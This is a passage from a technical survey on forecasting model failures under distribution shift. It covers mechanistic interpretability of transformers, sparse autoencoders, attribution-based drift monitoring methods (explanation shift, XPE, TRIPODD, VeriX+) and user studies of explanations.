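The second set of models that Li and colleagues analysed was 79 transformers, each with about 19 million parameters, that turn an English statement into a yes-or-no question. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" should become "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can form this question by moving the first helping verb to the front or by moving the main clause's helping verb. Both rules fit all the training sentences.

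The two rules produce different questions from the sentence "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Moving the main verb's "does" gives the correct "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while moving the first helping verb gives the incorrect "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

The researchers searched each model's first three layers for an attention head that, just before the question began, gave more than 0.2 of its attention to the main clause's helping verb on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. Using its presence to predict which models would apply the main-clause rule to unfamiliar sentences gave a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. Those figures imply that about 45 of the 59 models with the head mostly followed the rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it.

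This forecast is less accurate than the one for brackets but more useful, because the models differed essentially only in their random seeds and a developer could not have predicted their behaviour from the training settings. Ablating the heads changed the models' behaviour on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average. The heads therefore had no measurable effect on whether the models followed the rule, but they still helped to identify the models that did.

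### Predicting whether one answer is correct

Users of a language model more often need to know whether a particular answer is right. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, released in 2024. They started from mechanisms that earlier researchers had proposed to explain how such models solve certain tasks.

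In one task, the model reads that two people were working together and that one of them decided to give something away. It must then name the other person. The proposed mechanism includes an intermediate value that records whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues call such a value a causal variable.

To find where the model stores the variable, the researchers run the model on two prompts and copy part of its activations from one run into the other. If that part holds the variable, the output should change as the mechanism predicts. A training procedure searches for the part that best produces the predicted changes. The researchers then use that part in two ways.

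*Counterfactual simulation* tests whether the value from a new prompt still works elsewhere. Suppose a new prompt contains Chinese names, and the model answers with the second one. The researchers copy the variable from this run into familiar prompts that the model solves correctly, such as one about Clara and David where the answer is Clara, the first name. If the copied activations really encode "second", the model should now answer David. The score is

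(familiar prompts that give the predicted answer) / (familiar prompts tried).

A high score suggests that the model computed the variable properly on the new prompt, so its answer is probably right. The method does not need the correct answer to the new prompt.

*Value probing* takes less compute. The researchers train a linear classifier on familiar prompts to predict the variable's value from the model's activations. For a new prompt, the score is the classifier's confidence in the most likely value. The score should be low when the activations fall between those typical of different values or far from all of them.

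The researchers compared both methods with the model's confidence in its output and with an ordinary *probe*. The probe is also a linear classifier on activations, but it learns from examples of right and wrong answers and does not depend on a known mechanism. There were five tasks:

- naming the person who receives the object
- judging whether a price falls within a range
- naming the country a city is in
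- answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge
- obeying an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of the Harry Potter books

For each task, the researchers changed the prompts in two ways that did not alter how the model should solve the task. The next table gives the AUC on familiar prompts and on prompts with one of these changes. Half of the answers in each test were wrong.

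| Task and change | Best of four confidence scores | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.804 → 0.611 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Prices: new currency sign | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.888 → 0.777 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Cities: misleading examples | 0.836 → 0.739 | 0.895 → 0.858 | 0.603 → 0.652 | 0.908 → 0.931 |
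| MMLU: extra distracting option | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.798 → 0.774 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.774 → 0.649 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

On familiar prompts, the ordinary probe often matched or beat counterfactual simulation. After the change, counterfactual simulation led in all five rows, and it was the best method in eight of the ten shifted tests overall. Choosing a monitor by its performance on familiar data is therefore risky. When the researchers reworded the names task, the probe's AUC fell to 0.444, slightly worse than guessing.

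Counterfactual simulation had the largest advantage over confidence scores where the shift reduced accuracy most. In the cities task, the researchers gave the model two examples of cities from one country and then asked about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation had nearly equal AUCs (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC for confidence fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

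This is among the best evidence that knowledge of a model's workings can reveal failures that its confidence does not reveal. But Huang and colleagues define a shift relative to the task's mechanism, since they do not have the model's training data. Llama's training data surely included Chinese names and other currencies. They also selected changes that clearly lowered accuracy. The method requires a lot of computation, because the model must be run on many familiar prompts for each new answer. The researchers did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model for this reason.

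### Whether a forecast needs a causal explanation

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict whether those answers are right. Li and colleagues conclude that a feature can predict behaviour without causing it. These conclusions are easier to reconcile because the two teams were predicting different things.

Li and colleagues compared different models, so anything that tends to accompany nesting can help pick out the models that learned it, including a side effect of training. They mention that geneticists have linked red hair to people's tolerance of painkillers, and the link is useful for prediction even though hair colour presumably has no effect on the drug.

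Huang and colleagues compared different answers from one model, so they needed a signal that varied with the prompt. The presence of a particular attention head would not work, because the head is there for right and wrong answers alike. They found many features that varied with correctness on familiar prompts, but few still did after a distribution shift, and those tended to be in places in the model that also affected the answer.

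However, a causal role is not always necessary or sufficient for a good forecast. On the reworded names task, an ordinary probe on activations outside the causal variable reached an AUC of 0.749, compared with 0.665 for a similar probe on the variable itself. Some activations in early layers also strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these values easily whether or not it answers correctly.

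Knowing what causes a model's behaviour still matters for how long a forecast can be trusted. A correlation observed among 270 models may not hold for models trained differently, and the hierarchical heads did become less accurate predictors under new training settings. Repairing a model also requires knowing what causes its behaviour. A developer who wanted the counting rule and removed the sign-matching heads because they predicted nesting would have strengthened the nesting rule instead.

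### Harder problems and simpler signals

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) introduces a competition to test such forecasts on olympiad mathematics. Each entry receives a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle. The entry must predict whether the model will still correctly solve most of the changed versions. These changes can also systematically mislead large commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro.

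The organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. A probe on the model's activations reached up to 58.4% accuracy, and a classifier based on its confidence during the written reasoning reached up to 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures are uncertain by several points, so the ranking may not hold. These results are only baselines for competitors to beat, but they give no evidence that an ordinary probe detects fragile mathematical reasoning better than confidence does.

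A probe can also appear to reveal hidden knowledge that is already visible in the model's output scores. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), the small language model Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to every question in a test of whether items were valid, and its accuracy was no better than chance. But its score for "yes" usually exceeded its score for "no" by more when the item was valid. Counting an answer as "yes" only when this gap was large enough raised accuracy to 81%, without a probe.

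### Sparse autoencoders under shift

Hierarchical heads and causal variables are the product of detailed work on a single task. *Sparse autoencoders* could make that work less dependent on the task, because they divide a model's activations into many features without anyone specifying what to look for. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model of the time. If x is the list of activations for one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

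x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ,

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction of length 1 and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, which is never negative. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x).

The first term penalises a poor approximation, and the second keeps most features at zero. The largest version had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others responded to errors in code. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to test whether the features faithfully capture the model's computation.

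A feature can forecast a model's behaviour after a shift only if it keeps its meaning on unfamiliar inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 case in which researchers found a feature for refusing requests in a model's activations on chat conversations. The feature failed to generalise when the same model processed ordinary web text.

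Later results are also mostly discouraging. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that probes built on sparse autoencoder features fail to generalise to out-of-distribution tasks, and proposes a change to the autoencoder's training to address this. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that training an autoencoder to reproduce activations does not guarantee how its features will behave outside the training distribution. A feature that does not activate on unfamiliar inputs may seem precise but miss many examples of its concept.

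New combinations of familiar concepts are also difficult. A model can represent more concepts than it has activation dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), a straight boundary that detects a concept in familiar combinations can therefore be in the wrong place when two concepts first appear together. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both failed here. In simulations, the concepts could still be recovered from the activations by solving a separate optimisation problem for each input.

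*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how features in 27 autoencoders respond to six ways of altering a prompt. Features selected for their response moved in the same direction on new variants 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly chosen features. Features can therefore change in regular ways when a prompt changes, but this regularity does not show whether they keep the same meaning or whether the model's answer has become wrong.

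Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoid the question of meaning by counting active features. They trained a small language model on simple stories without typing errors, then added errors to new stories. When every word contained one, the model's activations contained nearly 30% more active features than on clean text. They combine this idea with the autoencoder's approximation error in an energy score:

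energy = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ fᵢ(x) · log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ),

where s is the median error on the autoencoder's training data and pᵢ is how often feature i was active there. Rare features count for more. At the same strength, a feature that was active on one example in a thousand adds about three times as much as one that was active on one in ten.

The researchers also added typing errors to MMLU questions. With errors in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features rose as the errors increased. Typing errors could cause both changes, so this result does not show that the number of active features identifies which answers are wrong. The energy score is best understood as an out-of-distribution detector that uses the model's internals without anyone interpreting the features. A spelling checker would find these errors more easily.

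Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, used features to forecast the effects of further training. Before training three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 817 mathematics examples, they put a few worked examples in the prompt and recorded which 100 features changed most. In one model, 57 of these were also among the 100 that changed most after training. They then measured how strongly each subject in a broad knowledge test involved the selected features. Across subjects, this score correlated at above 0.7 with the later change in performance. The method did not require anyone to specify a mechanism in advance, and it worked less well on raw activations. But it forecasts how further training will change a model, not whether an unchanged model will fail on new inputs.

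### Rules that nobody thought to look for

The two most detailed forecasts depended on prior knowledge. Li and colleagues knew the two rules that their models might learn and had strings on which those rules gave different answers. Huang and colleagues took their mechanisms from earlier research. For MMLU, they could use only the mechanism for choosing among lettered options, because nobody knows how the model answers questions on subjects as different as law and algebra. On familiar MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than confidence.

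Huang and colleagues argue that partial knowledge can still help and that automatic methods may eventually propose mechanisms for researchers to test. Li and colleagues expect larger models to be more difficult, because individual heads matter less in them and the possible rules are harder to identify outside artificial tasks.

Even in the bracket experiment, eighteen of the one-layer models followed a rule that the designers had not built into the data. They labelled an unfamiliar string true if it began with an opening bracket and false otherwise. They did not use this rule on familiar strings, where it would have caused many errors. The absence of hierarchical heads correctly implied that these models had not learned nesting, but it did not show what they would do instead. Li and colleagues found the rule from the models' answers to the unfamiliar strings.

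The developer of the wheat classifier would be in a weaker position than either team. They would have no similar models to compare it with and no reason to list "grey cloth means rust" among the rules it might have learned.

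## Monitoring explanations in deployed systems

An operator can detect a change in how a model uses its inputs without knowing which rule the model learned. Software computes feature attributions for each new prediction, compares them with attributions from before the launch, and alerts someone when they differ. The comparison doesn't require correct answers, or labels, so it can happen before anyone acts on the predictions. Mougan Navarro distinguishes this kind of monitoring from counting errors once labels arrive.

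Tests on the inputs or the predictions can run just as early, and they take less computation, so attributions have to improve on them.

### Measuring explanation shift

Mougan and colleagues measure explanation shift with a second classifier, which they call a detector:

1. Train the model, then compute Shapley values for its predictions on held-out data.
2. Compute Shapley values for its predictions on the new data.
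3. Label every held-out row 0 and every new row 1, and train the detector to predict this label from the Shapley values.
4. Measure the detector's AUC on rows that were not part of its training. An AUC near 0.5 means that it cannot tell the two sets apart, and a higher one indicates an explanation shift.
5. Read the detector's coefficients. The features with large coefficients are the ones whose attributions have changed.

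The detector is a linear model, so a person can read its coefficients directly.

Suppose that a model's output is x₁ + x₂, and that the two features are independent with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = aᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ),

where aᵢ is its coefficient and μᵢ its mean in the training data. Here each coefficient is 1 and each mean is 0, so φ₁ = x₁ and φ₂ = x₂.

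In the new data, the mean of x₁ moves to +1 and the mean of x₂ to −1. The average prediction stays at 0. The spread of the predictions doesn't change either, so a test on predictions finds nothing. But the average Shapley values move from 0 and 0 to +1 and −1. With equal numbers of old and new rows, the best possible detector is

log-odds that a row is new = φ₁ − φ₂ − 1,

and its AUC is 0.84. The coefficients of 1 and −1 show that both features have moved, and in which directions.

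A third feature that the model ignores would have a coefficient of 0, so its Shapley value would always be 0. If the mean of this feature moves, an input test raises an alarm, but the attributions stay the same.

| Change in the new data | Input test | Prediction test | Attribution test | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means of x₁ and x₂ move to +1 and −1 | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm | Unchanged |
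| Mean of the unused x₃ moves | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Unchanged |
| Correct output becomes x₁ − x₂ | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Rises |

The last column assumes that the correct output is x₁ + x₂ in the training data and in the first two rows. The third row shows a concept shift, which no test can detect without labels if the inputs stay the same.

An input test on x₁ and x₂ would detect the shift in the first row as well as a test on the attributions, and would identify the same features, because the Shapley values in this example are the input values themselves. In any linear model with independent features, each feature's attribution is its input value, recentred and rescaled.

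The second row holds only if the model gives x₃ a coefficient of exactly 0. Training on noisy data often leaves a small one, such as 0.001, so that φ₃ = 0.001(x₃ − μ₃). Rescaling a feature does not change the result of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, so the test would raise the same alarm for φ₃ as for x₃. An operator could avoid this with a measure that depends on the size of the change, such as the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that values have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

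Nonlinear models can ignore a feature more completely than linear models can. In an experiment with 50,000 rows, Mougan and colleagues shifted an irrelevant feature by one standard deviation. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the change in the input but found no change in the predictions or the attributions.

### Models that combine features

When a model combines features, its attributions can reveal changes that separate tests on each input miss. Mougan and colleagues generated two features that were independent in the old data and had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data, while each feature's own distribution stayed the same. The correct output was x₁ · x₂ plus a little noise, and the model was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests comparing the old and new data gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60 for the two features, but below 10⁻¹⁴⁷ for their Shapley values.

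This difference comes from the correlation between the features. If the model has learned the product exactly, each feature has a Shapley value of x₁x₂/2, which averages 0 when the features are independent and 0.1 when their correlation is 0.2. The standard deviation is about 0.5, so the average attribution shifts by only a fifth of a standard deviation. The p-values are tiny despite this small shift because the test used 50,000 rows from each distribution. The correct output is still the product, so a model that had learned it would remain accurate.

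A test on predictions would work here too, since the average prediction rises from 0 to 0.2. In a further experiment, the researchers therefore added a third feature, made the correct output x₁ · x₂ + x₃, and varied the correlation. A detector using attributions was more sensitive than one using predictions. In the ideal case, a correlation of 0.2 moves the predictions by 0.14 standard deviations and the attributions of x₁ and x₂ by 0.2. Variation in x₃ partly hides the change in the predictions but doesn't affect the attributions of the other two features. The detector's coefficients also correctly pointed to x₁ and x₂ and not to x₃.

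In their own comparison of methods, Mougan and colleagues report that tests on predictions detect the new correlation and ignore the irrelevant feature. The main advantages of attributions in these experiments are therefore that they are more sensitive and show which features are involved.

A linear detector will also miss some shifts. If the spread of x₁ in the first example doubles but its mean stays at 0, extreme attributions become much more common in both directions. No linear detector can then achieve an AUC above 0.5, except by chance. A more flexible detector could detect the change, but it would be harder to interpret, so the operator might need another explanation method to identify which features had changed.

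### Commuters in California and Puerto Rico

Mougan and colleagues tested the detector on real data from US census records. They trained a model on 2014 California data to predict whether a person's journey to work takes more than 20 minutes, then applied it to 2018 data. The detector's AUC was closest to its baseline for California, where only the year differed, and highest for Puerto Rico.

To find the features responsible, they refitted the detector on 1,000 random samples from California in 2014 and 1,000 from each new place, and compared the resulting coefficients. For Puerto Rico, the most important feature was citizenship status, probably because the census has a separate category for citizens born in Puerto Rico and other US territories, which few people in California belong to. An engineer could use this to decide whether to merge the categories or remove the feature. But counting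 the people in each category would also have revealed the change.

The AUC measures how differently the model treats people in each place, but not how much accuracy it loses there. Mougan and colleagues leave open whether their method would work for images or text. In his 2025 thesis, Mougan Navarro reports that further tests, including other census tasks and a survey of software developers, confirmed the main findings.

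### When a changed attribution means lost accuracy

The wheat model that gave cloth a weight of 2.9 and spots a weight of 2.2 shows why an explanation shift is hard to interpret. Each feature is either +1 or −1, and both average 0 in the training data. On farms, every photograph gets an attribution of −2.9 for cloth, and accuracy falls to 50%. A monitor's report of a large change in the cloth attribution would be correct. A test on predictions would also raise an alarm, because the model now labels every leaf healthy, but it would not identify the cloth.

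Suppose instead that the first feature is an accurate laboratory test for the fungus, and that a dry season leaves the crop free of rust. Every test is negative, so the first feature's attribution is again −2.9 for every photograph. The model again labels every leaf healthy, but this time all the labels are correct. The same change in a feature's attribution can therefore accompany either a collapse or an improvement in accuracy.

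The second feature, spots, helps distinguish the two cases. In the first, half of the leaves still have rust, so the average attribution for spots stays at 0. In the second, only a tenth of the leaves have spots, and the average falls to about −1.8. An agronomist who saw spots as often as before while the model predicted no rust would have good reason to investigate.

Decker and colleagues try to measure the harm directly. Their method, Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), pairs each new input with a similar old one using optimal transport, which finds the set of pairings with the smallest total distance. It assumes that each new input has the same label as its partner, and uses that label to estimate the model's error. Finally, it uses Shapley values to divide the change in estimated error among the features.

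For example, a model might predict that a pump is failing when its temperature plus its vibration level exceeds 100. A new reading has a temperature of 70 and a vibration level of 45. The old reading it is paired with had a temperature of 50 and a vibration level of 40, and the pump was healthy. XPE considers what the model would predict if only some of the features had changed.

| Features with their new values | Sum | Prediction | Estimated error |
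|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90 | Healthy | 0 |
| Vibration | 95 | Healthy | 0 |
| Temperature | 110 | Failing | 1 |
| Both | 115 | Failing | 1 |

Changing the temperature adds 1 to the estimated error, whether it changes before or after the vibration level. Changing the vibration level adds nothing. XPE therefore assigns the whole error to temperature, and an engineer would know to check that sensor first. Comparing ordinary attributions for the sum would show changes of 20 and 5, but not that only the first adds to the estimated error.

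If the pump really is overheating, however, the borrowed label is wrong. XPE would then report an error where the model had correctly noticed a fault. Decker and colleagues make this dependence on the labels precise. Suppose a transformation turns old inputs into new ones, and that it changes the probabilities of the labels by at most ε for any input. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then

|true loss − estimated loss| ≤ 2ε.

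With ε = 0.05, the estimate is within 0.10 of the true loss. This guarantee applies when the method uses the true transformation, but in practice XPE has to infer the pairings from samples, which can add further error. Assuming stable labels is reasonable for a dirty lens or a faulty sensor, since neither changes the correct answer. It is much less reasonable when the operator doesn't know what caused the shift.

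### How closely attribution changes follow real losses

Decker and colleagues tested XPE on four sets of small images, including handwritten digits and chest radiographs. They added eight kinds of corruption, such as fog, spatter and a zigzag line, and checked whether the scores matched the actual change in loss when they undid the corruption in some of the pixels. On four tabular datasets, they replaced a quarter of the values in a random column with the column's average, then checked across rows whether the column's score matched the change in loss.

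They also tried XPPE, a variant that uses the model's uncertainty instead of borrowed labels. The other two methods in the table are closer to existing monitoring practice. One measures how ordinary attributions differ between the old and new versions of an input, and the other keeps the attributions of features whose distributions have changed.

| Method | Correlation with the true change in loss, images | Correlation with the true change in loss, tabular data |
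|---|---|---|
| XPE | 0.25 to 0.82 | 0.03 to 0.43 |
| XPPE | 0.01 to 0.77 | −0.02 to 0.42 |
| Difference in attributions | −0.01 to 0.32 | −0.13 to 0.10 |
| Attributions of drifted features | −0.04 to 0.31 | −0.15 to 0.06 |

On images, XPE clearly outperformed the simpler methods. The conditions were favourable, because the corruptions left the correct labels unchanged and the borrowed labels were right for more than 85% of images. On tabular data, seven of XPE's eight correlations were 0.12 or lower. This is a poor result for an operator, because explanation shift was designed for tabular data and XPE is meant to add the link to accuracy that explanation shift lacks.

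The low correlations for ordinary attribution differences are direct evidence that an attribution can change a lot without a large loss. But Decker and colleagues measured this only for individual pixels and rows. A change that is weak evidence about any one row could still be informative when thousands of rows change together, which they did not test.

To test whether the highlighted features caused the problem, the researchers also removed the top 5% of pixels from each image and retrained the model. With pixels chosen by XPE, 20% to 48% of the loss caused by the corruption remained on three of the image datasets. On the chest radiographs, 96% remained, so removing the pixels hardly helped.

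XPE can also point to a bias in the training data. The researchers trained a spoken-digit classifier on male voices only, then tested it on groups with no women, half women and only women. As the share of women rose, XPE and XPPE assigned a growing share of the importance to the frequency bands in which typical male and female voices differ. The two simpler methods did not respond to the change. An engineer who knew about voices could recognise from those bands that the training data lacked women, even if nobody had recorded the speakers' sex.

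### Naming the features once labels arrive

Labels let an operator detect a decline in performance directly, but an error count does not show what caused it. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (Panda, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) describes TRIPODD, a method that uses labels to look for the features responsible.

TRIPODD compares a window of older labelled data with a window of recent labelled data. For each feature, it measures how much the model's loss falls in each window when that feature is added to a given set of others, with missing features set to 0. If adding leaf spots used to reduce a model's error from 50% to 10%, but now reduces it only to 30%, the contribution of spots has fallen from 40 percentage points to 20. TRIPODD repeats this calculation for many sets of other features and keeps the largest change, in either direction.

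To decide whether a feature's change is larger than chance would produce, the method mixes the two windows, draws 100 pairs of random samples from the mixture, and recalculates the change for each pair. If the actual change exceeds nearly all of these simulated changes, the method raises an alarm and includes the feature in the explanation.

Panda and colleagues compared TRIPODD with four established drift detectors that do not identify the features involved. On real data, where nobody knows exactly when the drift occurred, they retrained the model after each alarm and measured its average accuracy over the whole stream.

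| Data stream | TRIPODD | KSWIN | MDDM | DDM | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 57.2% | 59.7% | 56.7% | 56.5% | 57.8% |
| Electricity | 77.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 73.4% | 74.5% |
| Weather | 77.4% | 75.6% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 72.1% |
| Power supply | 72.6% | 72.3% | 72.3% | 71.7% | 72.0% |

TRIPODD clearly led on electricity prices, but two of the other detectors beat it on airlines, and the differences on power supply were small. Average accuracy is also an indirect measure, because it depends on how much the model gains from each retraining.

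Results were mixed on simulated data, where the timing of each drift is known. On one stream, TRIPODD detected every drift and 70% of its alarms were correct, while ADWIN detected 30% of the drifts but raised no false alarms. On a regression task, both detected every drift, but 40% of TRIPODD's alarms were correct, compared with 80% of ADWIN's.

The researchers also tried two methods that identify features but test only the inputs. On all the real data streams, both raised an alarm at every new window. An operator would have to either waste a great deal of effort retraining the model each time or ignore the alarms, which would make them useless. This supports the idea that monitoring should take the model into account, although the monitoring that did so here also used labels.

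In one case study, people labelled emails as interesting or uninteresting, and their interests changed from space to medicine. This was a concept shift, so only the labels could reveal it. TRIPODD attributed the drift to words related to those two subjects. One of the input tests also found relevant words, but the other picked out a word related to baseball.

Mougan Navarro describes another way to use labels, which is to train a second model on the new labelled data and compare its attributions with those of the old model. In his simulation, the correct output changed from x₁² · x₂ to x₁ · x₂². The two features had the same distribution, so swapping their roles left the distributions of inputs, labels and predictions unchanged. But the two models' attributions clearly differed, which showed that the features' roles had changed.

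Neither method can give a warning before the labels arrive, and by then the operator can count the errors directly. The attributions can still give a reason for the errors, which may help an engineer decide whether to retrain the model, repair a sensor or remove a feature.

### The size of an explanation

A monitor can also use a property of each explanation without interpreting it, such as its size. Heat maps can look normal on unfamiliar images, but the explanations in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) may become noticeably larger. Each explanation is a set of pixels. If those pixels stay fixed, no small change to the others can alter the prediction. Dropping any pixel from the set would lose this guarantee.

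The VeriX+ system starts with all the pixels and tries to discard as many as possible. It ranks them by how much a small change to each could affect the output, then takes batches of the least influential ones. A program for mathematically analysing neural networks checks whether changing a whole batch could alter the prediction. If not, VeriX+ discards the batch. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and checks each half.

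A small explanation means that a few pixels are enough to determine the prediction. When many are needed, small changes in many parts of the image could change the prediction, which suggests that the decision is fragile. For one digit classifier, explanations averaged 177 of the 784 pixels for correct predictions on ordinary images and 399 for wrong predictions.

Wu and colleagues then gave another digit classifier 300 digits, 300 photographs of objects and 300 photographs of traffic signs. Explanation size separated the digits from the object photographs with an AUC of 0.93 and from the traffic signs with an AUC of 0.98. The model's confidence had a lower AUC in both cases. Explanation size was roughly as good as confidence at detecting wrong predictions. A classifier that used both measures sorted right predictions from wrong ones with 82% accuracy for digits and 73% for traffic signs,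 compared with 50% for guessing.

This is one of the few cases in which an explanation beat a confidence score at detecting unfamiliar inputs. However, photographs are so different from handwritten digits that even a simple test of brightness or texture might separate them, but the researchers compared explanation size only with confidence. A harder test would use digits from a different country or a faulty scanner.

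A threshold on explanation size alone would also flag many correct predictions on images that an attacker has altered. When the first digit classifier got such an image right, the explanation averaged 466 pixels, more than for its wrong predictions on ordinary images. Training the model to resist such attacks reduced the average for correct predictions on ordinary images from 177 pixels to 128, so an operator would need to set a new threshold for each version of the model.

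The method is also slow. Even the fastest version took 42 seconds per image for the small network in the experiment with photographs, on a workstation with 16 processors. At that rate, 1,000 images would take almost 12 hours. For a small network that classified colour photographs, each explanation took over six minutes, so 1,000 would take more than four days.

### Alerts in commercial tools

According to Mougan and colleagues, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) were the first to propose using explanations to detect changes in a model. They monitored how much each feature contributed, to find possible bugs in the model's data pipeline. Finding such bugs is a more modest aim than predicting a loss of accuracy, and attributions may suit it better. If a software update starts recording weights in pounds instead of kilograms, the attribution for weight will probably jump at once, and an engineer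 can check the data without waiting for labels. A test on the inputs would also detect this change, but it would flag a similar change just as strongly in a feature that the model hardly uses.

Large cloud providers have since built attribution monitoring into their products. Decker and colleagues name Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor and Google Vertex AI Model Monitoring, which treat changes in importance scores as a sign that a model's performance may be declining. They object that nobody has established when such changes reliably indicate a decline, and that an alert does not show why the model might have got worse.

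Mougan Navarro includes a test from a 2022 paper on the SageMaker tool among the methods he compares with explanation shift. It uses NDCG, a measure from search engine research that compares two rankings. Applied to attributions, it checks whether the features still have the same order of importance. If aᵢ is the importance of feature i in the training data and rᵢ is its rank in the new data, then

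NDCG = (Σ aᵢ / log₂(rᵢ + 1)) / (the same sum with the original ranks).

The score is 1 when the order has not changed. For example, income, debt and age might have importances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in a loan model. If debt overtakes income, the score falls to 0.91. If age overtakes debt instead, it falls only to 0.98, because changes near the bottom of the ranking affect the score less.

A test of this kind ignores many small fluctuations, which should reduce false alarms, and it gives an operator a single number to track. But the importance of income could fall from 0.5 to 0.31 without changing the order, and the score would stay at 1. The test would also miss the shift in the model x₁ + x₂. If importance is measured by mean absolute Shapley value, both features rise from 0.80 to 1.17, so the ranking stays the same, even though the detector identifies the shift with an AUC of 0.84.

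Another common approach is to raise an alarm when an important feature drifts. Decker and colleagues point out that this can cause false alarms if the model is robust to that change. In the loan example, income might matter a lot near the level where the model starts to approve applications, but hardly at all above it. If rich applicants become richer, income has drifted, but the model's decisions stay the same.

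An operator could find out how useful such alerts are by recording them and checking the model's accuracy when the labels arrive. The operator would also need to check periods without alerts, which may contain failures that the tool missed. The experiments on explanation shift, XPE, TRIPODD and VeriX+ all used stored or simulated data, so they don't provide such a record for a live system.

### What analysts do with explanations

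Alerts are useful only if people can interpret them, and explanations may not help them do so. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a study with Feedzai, a company that detects financial fraud. Its analysts reviewed real online purchases already known to be fraudulent or legitimate. All of them saw the model's score, and some also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or a third attribution method. None of the explanations improved the analysts' decisions compared with the score alone.

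This result is more relevant to deployed systems than those of most laboratory studies, because the analysts did this work every day and the transactions were real. But the analysts judged individual transactions, not whether the model had started to fail. An engineer who compares attributions across thousands of transactions might notice a change that an analyst could not see in a single transaction.

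Chen and Talwalkar also report on a second task, a simplified version of finding suitable reviewers for scientific papers. Participants had to match a summary to the right document, and some saw text highlighted by standard explanation methods. Most of those who saw the highlights found them helpful, and the highlights made people more confident, but this group made worse decisions than participants who saw only the model's scores. Favourable feedback from users is therefore weak evidence that a monitoring display works.

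In one example, the correct document was the only one that mentioned rising river levels, but SHAP did not visibly highlight that detail. The researchers then built a method for this task that highlighted passages in each document that were similar to the summary, without trying to explain the model. People who saw these highlights did better than those who saw standard explanations or only scores. Telling people which facts bear on a decision may therefore help them more than telling them what influenced the model. In the apartment experiment, the warning about unusual numbers of bathrooms helped people in a similar way.

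Studies like the one at Feedzai are hard to organise because analysts have to take time away from their normal work. Chen and Talwalkar suggest screening explanations first with a program that stands in for the user. The program learns to predict the correct decision from everything an analyst would see, including the explanation. If an explanation does not make the program more accurate, it may contain little useful information. When they tried this with Feedzai's data, the results agreed with those from the analysts. This suggests that the explanations failed partly because they added little to the transaction details and the score, not only because the analysts misread them.
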